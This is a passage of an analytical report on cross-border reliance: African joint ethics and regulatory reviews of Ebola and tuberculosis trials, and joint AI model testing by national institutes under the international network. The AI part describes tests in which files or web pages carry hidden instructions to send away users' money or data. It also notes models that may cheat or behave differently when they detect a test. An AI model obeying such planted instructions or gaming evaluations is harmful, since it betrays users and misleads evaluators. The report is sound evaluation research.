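A sponsor, an international organisation or the authorities of at least two countries can ask for a joint review. The product must target a disease that is a health priority in Africa, and the trial must take place there. *Joint reviews and scientific advice* (Akanmori, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that follow.

AVAREF's secretariat, which WHO's African regional office runs, asks the national regulators and ethics committees to nominate reviewers. At a first meeting, the sponsor presents the product and the trial, and everyone agrees on a timetable. The sponsor then applies to each country separately and uploads the application to a secure WHO platform, where reviewers post questions. The sponsor answers them before the main meeting, where reviewers from all the countries discuss the unresolved points with the sponsor. Each country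 then issues its own decision, and the secretariat follows up on late ones. A regular review should take 60 days, an expedited one 30 and an emergency one 10 to 14.

Other countries can observe a joint review. AVAREF reports that between April and September 2025, four countries reviewed a trial of a way to prevent Ebola after exposure, with four more as observers. Regulators and ethics committees in countries that took no part in a review can still use some of the reports, which AVAREF releases once it has reviewed their request and they have signed a confidentiality agreement.

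AVAREF's secretariat does not judge applications. It asks countries to sign a memorandum committing them to the timetable, but it cannot enforce the deadlines and depends on countries' goodwill. The *Guideline for Joint and Assisted Reviews of Clinical Trial Applications* (2020) only encourages countries to adopt the procedure. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call AVAREF the only working system of mutual recognition for ethics review across borders that they know of. "Joint review" is a more accurate term, because each country makes its own decision and a local committee may still opt out.

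### An Ebola vaccine trial in Uganda

The Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. Janssen, a drug company, had a two-dose vaccine and planned a Phase 1 trial (an early safety test) in healthy adults in several African countries. *Implementation of accelerated research* (Kitonsa, Ggayi and colleagues, 2020) gives the dates for the Ugandan site, all in 2015.

| Date | Step |
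|---|---|
| 13 January | The site applies to the ethics committee of the Uganda Virus Research Institute |
| 19 January | The committee sends its first comments |
| 3–4 February | Regulators and ethics committees from Ghana, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda review Janssen's applications together in Arusha, Tanzania |
| 9 February | Janssen amends the protocol |
| 13 February | The site sends the amended protocol to the ethics committee |
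| 5 March | The committee approves the trial, and the site applies to Uganda's drug regulator |
| 6 March | The site applies to the national science council |
| 18 March | The regulator and the science council both approve the trial |
| 4 May | The first participant receives a dose |

Approval took 64 days. In Arusha, Janssen presented the protocol and answered questions, and the authorities agreed to decide within a set time. American, European and Canadian regulators advised the authorities, because the vaccine used modified viruses that few African reviewers had assessed. Some of the authorities had believed that a sponsor should not discuss an application with its reviewers. Kitonsa and colleagues, who included Janssen employees, concluded that such a discussion need not bias the decision and that it made the later approvals faster.

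The evidence that the joint meeting sped up approval is suggestive at best. Approval and enrolment of the 47 participants together took about seven months of work, compared with at least a year for a similar trial at the same unit, but the joint meeting was only one of several things the team did differently. The site also asked every reviewing body for an expedited review, worked overtime and was in touch with the authorities almost daily. The Ugandan ethics committee had already sent comments two weeks before the meeting.

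The Ugandan reviews also ran mostly one after another. Participants in Arusha had discussed reviewing in parallel during epidemics, but the site applied to the drug regulator only on the day the ethics committee approved the trial. The regulator then took 13 days. Applying to both at once might have saved most of that time without any agreement between countries.

### Joint reviews and late decisions

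Other Ebola vaccine trials of the period do not show that joint review is quicker. In the list compiled by Akanmori and colleagues (2018), countries that reviewed small Phase 1 trials alone approved them in two to three weeks, while joint reviews took one to three months. The comparison is unfair because the joint reviews covered four or five countries at once and sometimes larger trials. Guinea approved a Phase 3 trial in two weeks through an "assisted review", in which outside experts help a single country. Assisted review may be the better choice when a country lacks expertise and no neighbouring country is involved.

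The countries agreed on how much risk was acceptable, but they did much less to check whether the trial sites kept to the conditions. Only one country inspected its sites before a trial began. The others lacked the staff and expertise to do so, and the training that would have helped them never took place.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, 13 African countries took part in ANTICOV, a large trial of treatments. About 70% of the authorities in its emergency joint review decided within 25 days, according to Akanmori and colleagues (2025). Rahimzadeh and colleagues, apparently describing the same review, put the figure at 12 of 14 countries. Twenty-five days is well beyond the emergency track's limit, but the sponsor thought separate applications would have taken longer. Ethics committees caused some of the delay. Some countries also sent further questions outside the joint review, sometimes after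 the sponsor had answered them adequately.

A later review had similar problems. In January 2024, reviewers from Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia met in Addis Ababa to assess a Phase 3 trial of M72/AS01E, a tuberculosis vaccine for teenagers and adults. *Joint review for a phase 3 multicentre vaccine candidate against tuberculosis* (Iwu-Jaja, Rodgers et al., 2025) reports the reviewers' opinions. The reviewers praised the organisation and the chance to learn from one another. They also complained that protocols reached some countries late, that rigid national committees made it hard to use the joint recommendations, and that the sponsor was slow to pay national fees. Some reviewers could not download the documents, and some had to look for food in town. The secretariat gathered this feedback on its own work, so the criticisms deserve more weight than the praise.

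### Ethiopia's guideline on reliance

AVAREF's members can also rely on a review that another body has finished, which takes less work than a joint review. Ethiopia wanted more clinical trials and saw reliance as one way to attract them. The Ethiopian Food and Drug Authority's *Guideline for Reliance and Joint Clinical Trial Oversight* (2025) covers both reliance and joint review.

The guideline cites WHO's 2021 guidance on good reliance practices and has five principles. Under sovereignty, Ethiopia decides when to rely on others and judges benefits and risks for its own population. Reliance must have a basis in national law, and the authority must be open about why it relies on a particular body. Consistency means treating similar applications alike. Both sides must be competent, including the relying authority, which needs enough expertise to make critical decisions. Without that expertise,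 it could not tell when a foreign assessment had missed something that mattered locally.

The table adds up the guideline's target times, in working days.

| Route | Target | What Ethiopia does |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 9 | Checks local documents, such as the translated consent form and the Ethiopian ethics approval |
| Abridged review | 14 | Also assesses parts of the application, for example how local diet or medical practice affects the risks |
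| Expedited joint review | 21–24 | Reviews the application and questions the sponsor alongside other countries |
| Regular joint review | 43–50 | The same, with more time |

Ethiopia's regulatory authority uses verification for trials that a trusted regulator has already approved. If it thinks a trial poses a risk to Ethiopian participants, it carries out an abridged review instead. Neither route replaces Ethiopia's own ethics review, so the authority relies only on the other regulator's scientific judgement.

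The nine days for verification do not include the first regulator's review, so they overstate its speed advantage over joint review. Ethiopia also cannot change the protocol while that regulator is examining it. If the trial left out pregnant women or compared the drug with a treatment that Ethiopian hospitals do not use, Ethiopia could object only afterwards. Joint review takes longer but gives Ethiopia a say. A government with few AI specialists would face the same choice between accepting a foreign institute's finished report and joining the test early enough to influence it.

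### Why committees mistrusted mutual recognition

The COVID-19 Clinical Research Coalition asked whether ethics committees could go further in an emergency and recognise one another's decisions. Rahimzadeh and colleagues reviewed the literature on single ethics review. Vasiliki Rahimzadeh also held informal discussions with 12 people from the Coalition and its members' institutions between November 2020 and January 2021. The 12 participants belonged to ethics committees in the Americas, the Caribbean, Europe, Central Asia and Africa.

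A single committee was expected to save time by checking the study design, data protection and the completeness of the consent form for everybody, which would leave local committees free to consider whether the trial suited their communities. Everyone in the discussions said that COVID-19 protocols had strained their committees and that part of the review had moved to a central body as a result.

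But they could not see what authority a local committee would keep, and feared that its views would be left out of the decision. Some thought the existing rules for ethics review already favoured Western ideas over local ones. Mutual recognition would also have required changing the law in Brazil and reorganising part of the health ministry in Ghana and Nigeria.

These objections came from a history of unequal research. People in poorer countries had joined COVID-19 vaccine trials, but rich countries received most of the early benefit. One modelling study linked the unequal distribution of vaccines to at least 1.3 million excess deaths. National ethics review gave committees that had watched this happen one of their few ways to refuse a study they thought exploitative. Rahimzadeh and colleagues suggest that reviews should cover compulsory compensation for people injured in research and the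 sharing of its benefits. Faster approval would not settle who pays if a participant in Lagos is harmed in a trial approved by a committee in London.

Twelve informal conversations cannot show how common these views are, but Dove and Garattini heard similar concerns when they interviewed 25 experts on research ethics, mostly about studies of health and genetic data. Interviewees, particularly those from Africa, feared a double standard in which African committees would have to recognise Western decisions without getting the same recognition in return. They also asked whether international projects would build up local research or only extract data from it.

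Other interviewees suspected that committees used local context as an excuse to keep control. One asked what evidence there was that local context mattered. A Ghanaian expert thought that a committee in Accra might not understand customs elsewhere in the country, but conceded that nobody had tested whether local committees did better. A committee can be both concerned for participants and reluctant to give up power, and the interviews are not enough to tell the two motives apart.

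Many interviewees advised starting small, with one ethics review for a whole country and then an agreement between two countries. Uganda has taken the first of these steps. It began accrediting its ethics committees in 2009, and since a 2014 reform one committee has been able to give an opinion for the whole country.

### Three alternatives in India

Even ethics committees in the same country can mistrust one another. Between August and October 2024, researchers at the Indian Council of Medical Research, a government body, surveyed people with experience of multi-hospital trials in India. Noronha, Cherian and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 106 researchers and 136 ethics committee members in *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*.

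The survey compared the present system, in which each hospital's committee reviews the trial, with three alternatives. In a joint review, representatives of all the hospitals' committees would meet and decide together. In a designated review, one hospital's committee would lead, and the others would consider only local matters. In the third, a national or regional committee would lead and leave local matters to the hospitals.

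No option won a majority. Keeping the present system was the choice of 21% of researchers and 31% of committee members. Researchers most often chose designated review (30%), while committee members narrowly preferred joint review (32%). A national or regional committee was supported by 22% of researchers and 16% of committee members. Researchers seem to have cared more about speed, and committee members about taking part in the review.

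Respondents also expected problems. For designated review, 72% of researchers and 68% of committee members thought that decisions could seem unilateral. About two-thirds of each group worried that, under joint review, the hospital's own committee would still have to monitor a trial it had not fully taken part in deciding on. American hospitals are in a similar position under single review.

These percentages are a rough guide. The council invited people through its networks and a government register, and about 12% of those it invited directly replied. Respondents were probably more interested in reform than most of their colleagues. The council also had an interest in the subject, since it published draft guidelines for single ethics review in 2025.

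Committees may also have a financial interest in keeping reviews local. Noronha and colleagues cite earlier studies in which local committees stood to lose revenue under central review, and one of Dove and Garattini's interviewees said that committees feared losing their share of research. AVAREF avoids some of this conflict because sponsors still pay each country, but it charges nothing for its own work and so depends on WHO and donors. Akanmori and colleagues (2025) suggest that sponsors could make one payment to the secretariat, which would divide it among the national regulators. Any scheme that moves a review elsewhere has to replace the fees that paid for local staff, or the relying body may lose the people it needs to check the outside review.

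### The case for reliance, and who relies on whom

In November 2025, IFPMA, the international federation of drug companies, proposed in *Considerations on the use of reliance in clinical trials review* that regulators rely on one another mainly for assessing a trial's methods and the quality of the experimental drug. Sponsors send nearly the same documents on these subjects to every country, so a second full assessment adds little. IFPMA would apply reliance to ethics only selectively, and national committees would keep control of matters such as consent, data protection and insurance. Each regulator would still make its own final decision.

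This division is sensible because a contaminated batch of vaccine is contaminated in every country, whereas fair payment to participants depends on local wages. However, IFPMA's members would benefit from faster approvals, and its paper has no figures for the time reliance would save. The pilots it recommends in particular diseases or trial phases could supply those figures.

The objection to reliance is that rich countries will do the reviews and poor countries will rely on them. IFPMA's own conditions support this concern, since they call for regulators with established capability to do the reviewing. Ethiopia's guideline names 36 national regulators that the country will rely on, 32 of them European and the others from the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. It names no African national regulator, but it includes AVAREF, the regional joint assessments in which Ethiopia takes part.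 It also includes any regulator that WHO places in the top two of its four maturity levels, so an African regulator can qualify once it earns one of those ratings.

Rich countries accept much less in return. The FDA uses results from African trials, for example, but HHS has apparently never recognized any foreign system as equivalent.

One-way reliance can be fair. A small regulator can save its few specialists for a malaria trial by accepting a European review of a drug's manufacturing. The arrangement becomes unfair if the relying country cannot realistically refuse it, or never gets the practice it needs to become a reviewer itself. IFPMA asks for training in poorer countries but does not say in its paper who would pay for it.

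Akanmori and colleagues (2025) reply that joint review builds this capacity. Less experienced reviewers work beside experienced ones, learn how they reason and come to trust them, which makes later reliance easier to justify. The Ebola reviews show some sign of this. WHO records that in April 2015, two months after Ghana took part in the Arusha meeting, Ghana's regulator helped Sierra Leone assess the same vaccine, along with Nigeria's regulator and the American, European and Canadian agencies. Ghana may already have had the skills, though, and nobody has measured reviewers' abilities before and after a series of joint reviews. In the M72 review, countries with less knowledge or fewer representatives contributed less to the discussion, so the reviewers with the most to learn may have gained the least. The reviewers asked for training sessions and for each country to send at least two regulators.

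An outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 and tested the relationship between African and European regulators. WHO declared an emergency on 17 May. According to the Health Research Authority's *Ebola vaccine fast-track review* (2026), the first human trial of a vaccine against this virus took place in Britain. Researchers at Oxford applied for approval on 24 June and had vaccinated a volunteer by mid-July.

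EMA described the outbreak as the first emergency in which it had worked with the African Medicines Agency, a new continental body that coordinates regulators. The two agencies drew on AVAREF's expertise and published a joint position paper in October on how to test vaccines against the virus. allAfrica's *African, European Regulators Push Ebola Vaccine Trials* (2026) reports that the paper called for trials without unnecessary delay but with strict protection for participants, particularly vulnerable groups. Co-writing this advice put the African agency in a stronger position than receiving a finished European assessment would have. Fletcher's *WHO Greenlights Two Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Vaccine Candidates For Phase 2/3 Trials* (2026) reports that WHO had cleared two candidates by 5 November. Each country that hosts a trial still has to approve it.

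## Joint tests of AI models by national institutes

A government that accepts a foreign test of an AI model assumes that its own testers would get about the same result. National institutes have checked that assumption several times by testing the same models together. Their first scores often differed, sometimes because one team's code had a bug and sometimes because the teams made different but reasonable choices. When two institutes agreed on detailed criteria in advance, most of their overall results were close.

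### The network and its exercises

The institutes did most of their joint testing through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's mission statement set four priorities: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Members said they might run joint tests and share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate". They did not promise to accept one another's results, although others have since proposed that they do so.

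In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the name reflects the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator.

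Members differ in how they describe the work. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) takes part to advance practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Other members can agree with CAISI on how to measure a model without sharing those aims. If they had to rely on its results, they would have reason to ask whether the aims affected which models and risks it chose to test.

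| Exercise | Members that took part | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, autumn 2024 | Singapore, UK and US ran the tests, with advice from others | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading and knowledge in several languages |
| Second exercise, results from February 2025 | All except the US; Singapore, Japan and UK led | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages, and hacking |
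| Third exercise, 2025 | All except the US; Singapore and UK led | Six unnamed models, two of them as judges | Agents that leak data, commit fraud or hack |
| Bilateral study, June 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | Three unnamed models, plus one as judge | Agents that leak data during ordinary work |

### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. One contains school maths problems. Another asks questions about short texts, some of which do not contain the answer, to see whether the model invents one. The table gives the percentage scores reported by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

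| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), before debugging | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School maths, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading (SQuAD 2.0) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was still 4.9 points below the British one and 6.5 below the American one. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to differences in how their programs picked out the model's final answer and how much text they let it write. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points.

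On the reading test, the three teams prompted the model differently. The American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, with four examples from Singapore and none from Britain. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, and both were correct for the method used.

A relying body would have to treat these two gaps differently. A coding error makes a score wrong, and an outsider with the records can find it. When elicitation differs, several scores are valid, and which one matters depends on the purpose. For a dangerous ability, the highest score is usually the most informative, because a determined user could put the same effort into eliciting it.

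The American institute also ran a knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples were all in English, which may have affected the results. Members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

The pilot's conditions favored agreement between the teams. The benchmarks were so easy that they no longer distinguished well between current models, which the network accepted because it wanted to study the testing process. The teams also met weekly and could keep looking for faults once they saw that their numbers differed. An institute that tested alone and got 89.9% might not have suspected a fault.

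### The second exercise

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise and published its first results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), lists participants from every member except the United States. According to Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, the exercise showed that scoring is subjective, translation is imperfect and automatic marking has limits. All three problems recurred when the network went on to test agents.

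### Agents in nine languages

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as an email account or a web browser. Testing one is harder than marking answers to questions, because testers have to build the tools and judge every step. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the two strands of the network's third exercise. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on hacking.

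For the first strand, the institutes translated 156 English tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore's institute ran the main tests on two agents: Model A, a larger model whose developer keeps its inner workings private, and Model B, a smaller one that anyone can download. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent opened contained an instruction to send away the user's money or data. The agent passed if it ignored the instruction and continued with the request. In the remaining tasks, the user meant no harm, but the request was vague or risky, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

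Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B passed about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English than in the other languages overall, but not for every model or type of task.

These rates depend on both safety and skill. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such a failure. Lack of skill could also raise the pass rate. Canada's team found that hidden instructions succeeded less often in Farsi than in English, and suspected that the agents were worse at carrying them out in Farsi. It expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

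The strand is weak evidence on whether two institutes would get the same scores, because one institute ran nearly all the tests. That institute ran each combination of model and language only once, so a gap of two percentage points was a difference of about three tasks. The strand did test whether different markers agree.

### How far AI judges agree with people

A large test produces more transcripts than people can read, so evaluators often have another model mark them. In the third exercise, two AI judges and people who knew the language marked every transcript. One judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the British institute UK AISI, gives averages of about 23% and 28%.

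The AI judges were usually more lenient than the human graders. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In other tasks, when an agent began something harmful and then stopped to ask a question, the human graders failed it for having started, but some judges passed it because it had not finished.

Some of this disagreement probably came from the tasks themselves. The human markers also disagreed with one another, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. A judge cannot reliably match the human answer when the humans do not agree on one.

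Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A health ministry in Nairobi would therefore have more reason than one in Paris to doubt a foreign score that came only from an AI judge, and would need its own Kiswahili speakers to check the transcripts.

### What moved the scores in the hacking tests

The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia's institute ran the second strand on two other downloadable models, E and F. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. In each task, the agent had to break into or decode something and find a hidden piece of text. The institutes first agreed on a common set-up, which gave the agent ten attempts at each task. Each institute then varied one setting at a time to see how much the success rate changed.

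The choice of benchmark affected the results most. In one set of baseline runs, Model F solved about 57% of the 79 tasks in Intercode, the easier benchmark, and about 8% of the 40 professional-level challenges in Cybench. Model E solved about 68% and 11%. Changing the instructions had no significant effect. Removing one of the agent's main tools didn't either, because the agents usually found a way around it. Doubling the limit on text an agent could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Both models were weak by today's standards, however, and Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could hide what a stronger model can do.

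Chance variation between attempts affected the results more than most of these settings did. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did so on 39. Two institutes that each tried such a task once could honestly report opposite results. In this exercise, uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Faults in the test also affected the scores. Four of ten attempts at one Intercode task failed because of a typo that named a nonexistent file, "encrypt.txt", instead of "encrypt.py". A keyword search found signs of such problems, including missing files and failed downloads, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A better agent might still have succeeded, because the tasks could be solved in other ways. An institute that reported only the success rate would have unknowingly understated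 both models' ability.

The published results contain an error about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Several analyses in the body of the report found that Model E did worse at high temperatures, with its average Intercode score falling by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings, while Model F barely changed. The list of key findings at the end swaps the two models, and UK AISI repeats the error on its website. A government that relied only on the summary would have been misinformed about both models.

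### Singapore and South Korea run the same tasks separately

A study that Singapore and South Korea published in June 2026 provides the best evidence on whether two institutes get the same answer. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe 12 office tasks, six designed by each institute. In one, an agent must schedule a meeting with an outside company and send round a summary of the previous meeting without revealing that its own side is thinking of suing. In another, it must book a flight and add it to a shared calendar without exposing passport details. The study tested whether agents leak information while doing ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

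The institutes agreed on the tasks, the three models, the judge and the marking criteria. Each task had between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the job correctly and some for handling data safely. The criteria were as factual as possible. For example, markers checked whether an email contained an API key (a kind of password for software) instead of whether it contained "sensitive information".

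Each institute then built its own test environment. Singapore wrote its own software and mostly used simulated services, such as databases and email. South Korea used Inspect, a British testing tool, and connected its agents to some live services. In both environments another model played the user, but the agents contacted it in different ways. Each institute ran every model ten times on every task.

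The table counts the runs, out of 60 in each cell, in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Tasks designed by | Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 | 9 |
| Singapore | B | 35 | 21 |
| Singapore | C | 14 | 16 |
| South Korea | A | 12 | 12 |
| South Korea | B | 20 | 19 |
| South Korea | C | 10 | 11 |

On this strict measure, five of the six pairs of results are within two runs of each other, and both institutes ranked the models in the same order on each set of tasks. Baek and colleagues stress the differences between the two sets of results and the difficulty of reproducing scores with independently built systems, but the results are closer on this measure than that emphasis suggests. The percentages in the paper look further apart partly because Singapore left 17 unfinished runs out of its calculations, while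 the table counts them as runs that did not meet every criterion.

The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks. It handled data safely in 60 of 60 runs in Singapore and 59 of 60 in South Korea, but it did the job properly in 35 runs in one environment and 21 in the other. That gap is too large to attribute to chance. Baek and colleagues do not identify its cause, but differences in the tools or the simulated user could explain it.

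Two institutes can also get similar totals but different results on individual tasks. In the South Korean environment, Model C met every criterion in 8 of its 10 runs on a task about welcoming new employees without passing on their predecessors' passwords. In Singapore's environment, it did so in no more than 4. A government interested in the overall risk of leaks could have used either institute's figures, but one planning to use the agent for staff records would have got quite different advice from each.

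Some runs that appeared safe did not test safety. If an agent did not send an email, the institutes could not judge whether it would have leaked something in it, so they marked the criterion as not applicable. For Model C on South Korea's tasks, Singapore marked 2.5% of the safety criteria as not applicable and South Korea marked 19.1%. Singapore excluded unfinished runs, which may account for some of the gap. A safety score therefore needs to be reported with the percentage of criteria marked as not applicable.

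Precise criteria also seem to have made the AI judge more reliable. People checked a tenth of the transcripts and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of individual criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's. Agreement on whole transcripts, the measure closest to the one in the third exercise, was 91.7% in Singapore's sample. The tasks and models differed between the exercises, so better criteria may not explain all of the improvement. At clinical trial sites, American and European inspectors likewise agreed most about departures from the protocol.

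The study leaves out much of what a foreign evaluation would involve. Singapore and South Korea chose the tasks together and used the same judge, so any bias in the judge would have shifted both sets of scores in the same direction. Institutes that each designed their own test of "data leakage" would probably get results that differ more, because they might define a leak differently.

### The practices agreed in February 2026

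The members had discussed good practice at their San Diego meeting, and on 13 February 2026 the network published the points on which they agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight:

- Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and say so in their report.
- They should explain their methods and choices so that others can repeat the test.
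- They should match the effort they put into elicitation to the question, which may be about a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- They should check the quality of the test and the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
- They should describe each evaluation separately, including how they elicited the model's abilities.
- They should make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
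- They should report uncertainty and make the test conditions resemble real use.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Two institutes could follow all eight and still score the same model at 73% and 83% on a reading test, as happened in the pilot, but a reader of both reports could see why.

Members did not settle whether a test should start from a theory of how the ability being tested could cause harm, what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much they should disclose, or how flexible a standard report form should be. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but did not agree on how.

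### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document draws heavily on draft American guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and goes through computer-marked tests in order. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as help for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations other than the developer.

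Evaluators first define the ability they want to measure and explain why the test measures it. A score on graduate-level science questions, for example, may not show how useful a model would be in a laboratory.

When the institutes choose a benchmark, they check that its questions are neither too easy nor too hard, look at individual items, and consider whether the model may have seen the answers during training.

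To keep results comparable, institutes should always mark every model the same way. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may work badly with another.

When eliciting a model's abilities, evaluators divide the questions into three groups. They typically explore with two to five questions. As a rule of thumb, they then use 70% to 80% of the set to improve their prompts and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Without the split, they could keep adjusting a prompt until it suited those particular questions, and the score would overstate the model's ability. They also record every setting they tried and their reasons for dropping any.

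The institutes start joint tests with small trial runs and keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, including the AI judge's reasoning. They also record the exact model version, the company that hosted it, the version of the test code and all settings.

To debug a test, testers read transcripts, particularly of failures and odd results, and check a sample of the AI judge's marks against human ones. They look for cheating, such as finding the answers online, and for signs that a model behaves differently because it has detected a test. They also compare early results with published scores, because a hosting company may be running a compressed or faulty version of the model.

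Many of these steps address problems from the joint exercises. Full logs would have helped to find Singapore's maths fault, and comparing results with published scores might have revealed a problem even without partners. But the network's guidance is voluntary, and no inspectors check compliance as regulators do for E6.

The document's scope is also narrow. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of agents, of how likely a model is to misbehave, and of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task, as well as how to build a new test and interpret results. The network notes that many of the document's practices also apply to agents, but the document does not cover the particular problems of the third exercise or the Singapore–Korea study. A government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to allow would need evidence from several of the omitted kinds of test. Members plan to work on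 agents next.

### What evaluators should share and withhold

Three institutes published papers on the open questions alongside the guidance. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, France about priorities when resources are short, and Canada about disclosure, the question that matters most to a relying body. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of Canada's industry department, ISED, recommends openness by default. Evaluators should state the purpose and method of the test, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflict of interest, such as a financial link to the developer.

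In the paper's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, roughly the range of scores expected on similar questions. Another model that scores 87 may be no better. In the Singapore–Korea study, where each figure came from about 60 runs, differences of several points between the two institutes could also be due to chance.

Canada wants evaluators to withhold three kinds of material. The first is test questions that contain dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. Evaluators should instead describe how they built and checked these questions, perhaps with harmless invented examples. The second is the details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards, which criminals could copy. The third is a large part of any test set, because developers may train later models on published questions, and the test would then measure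 memory.

The paper distinguishes three audiences. The public would see the least. Trusted bodies, including governments and the network's own members, could receive more under suitable controls, and developers might need full details of a weakness to fix it. A government relying on another body's review would need the access given to trusted bodies. Otherwise it could learn that a model had failed a biology test but could not check whether the questions were sensible, and it would have to accept the reviewing body's findings on the most dangerous abilities without checking them.

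Secrecy also makes it harder to repeat a test. The network's large exercises relied mainly on public benchmarks, which any member could run but which may have been in a model's training data. Private questions avoid that problem only if few people hold them. Canada suggests that network members are well placed to keep sets of private questions, which would work best if members were willing to share them with one another.

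### Britain and the United States

None of the network's exercises tested a model before its release. The British and American institutes had jointly tested two unreleased models in late 2024, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The developers gave them early access by agreement, and each institute ran its own tests in areas such as hacking and biology.

The network's joint tests compared methods on models that were already available, and after the pilot the institutes mostly withheld the models' names. A government could learn testing methods from this work, but could not use it to decide whether to allow a particular product. The British and American reports, by contrast, covered named models when a warning would have been most useful. But the two teams did not simply run the same tests side by side, so their results are a poor measure of whether one institute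 would reproduce the other's scores.

In the network's recent publications, the two institutes cooperate mainly on methods. They have written a joint paper on analysing test logs, which the July guidance recommends. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and Britain coordinates the group. The United States is not listed among the participants in the third exercise, but the hacking strand used CAISI's version of Cybench, so British, European and Australian testers were already relying on American code.

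## Accepting another jurisdiction's AI evaluation in law

Even when two institutes get the same result from the same test, their governments need a law that lets them use it. As of early December 2026, neither the European Union nor California has a procedure for accepting a foreign government's evaluation of an AI model in place of its own, and Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. EU rules come closest, since they let developers bring in outside evaluators of any nationality. They could also let some foreign bodies check AI products under EU law, but not the general-purpose models that national institutes test.

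### The European Commission's power to test models

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk" because they rival the most capable models available. The Act presumes that the stricter rules apply to a model if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. In a July 2025 statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code said they expected the stricter rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

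Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to test these models itself through its AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for testing. The Office may check whether a model's developer is obeying the Act, but only if the information already gathered is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks in the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

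The condition on compliance checks may give foreign evaluations a role. If a developer's file includes a thorough British report that settles whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the Office may have no ground to repeat the test as a compliance check. This would be a form of reliance. The Office could still test the model to investigate a systemic risk, since the condition does not apply to those investigations.

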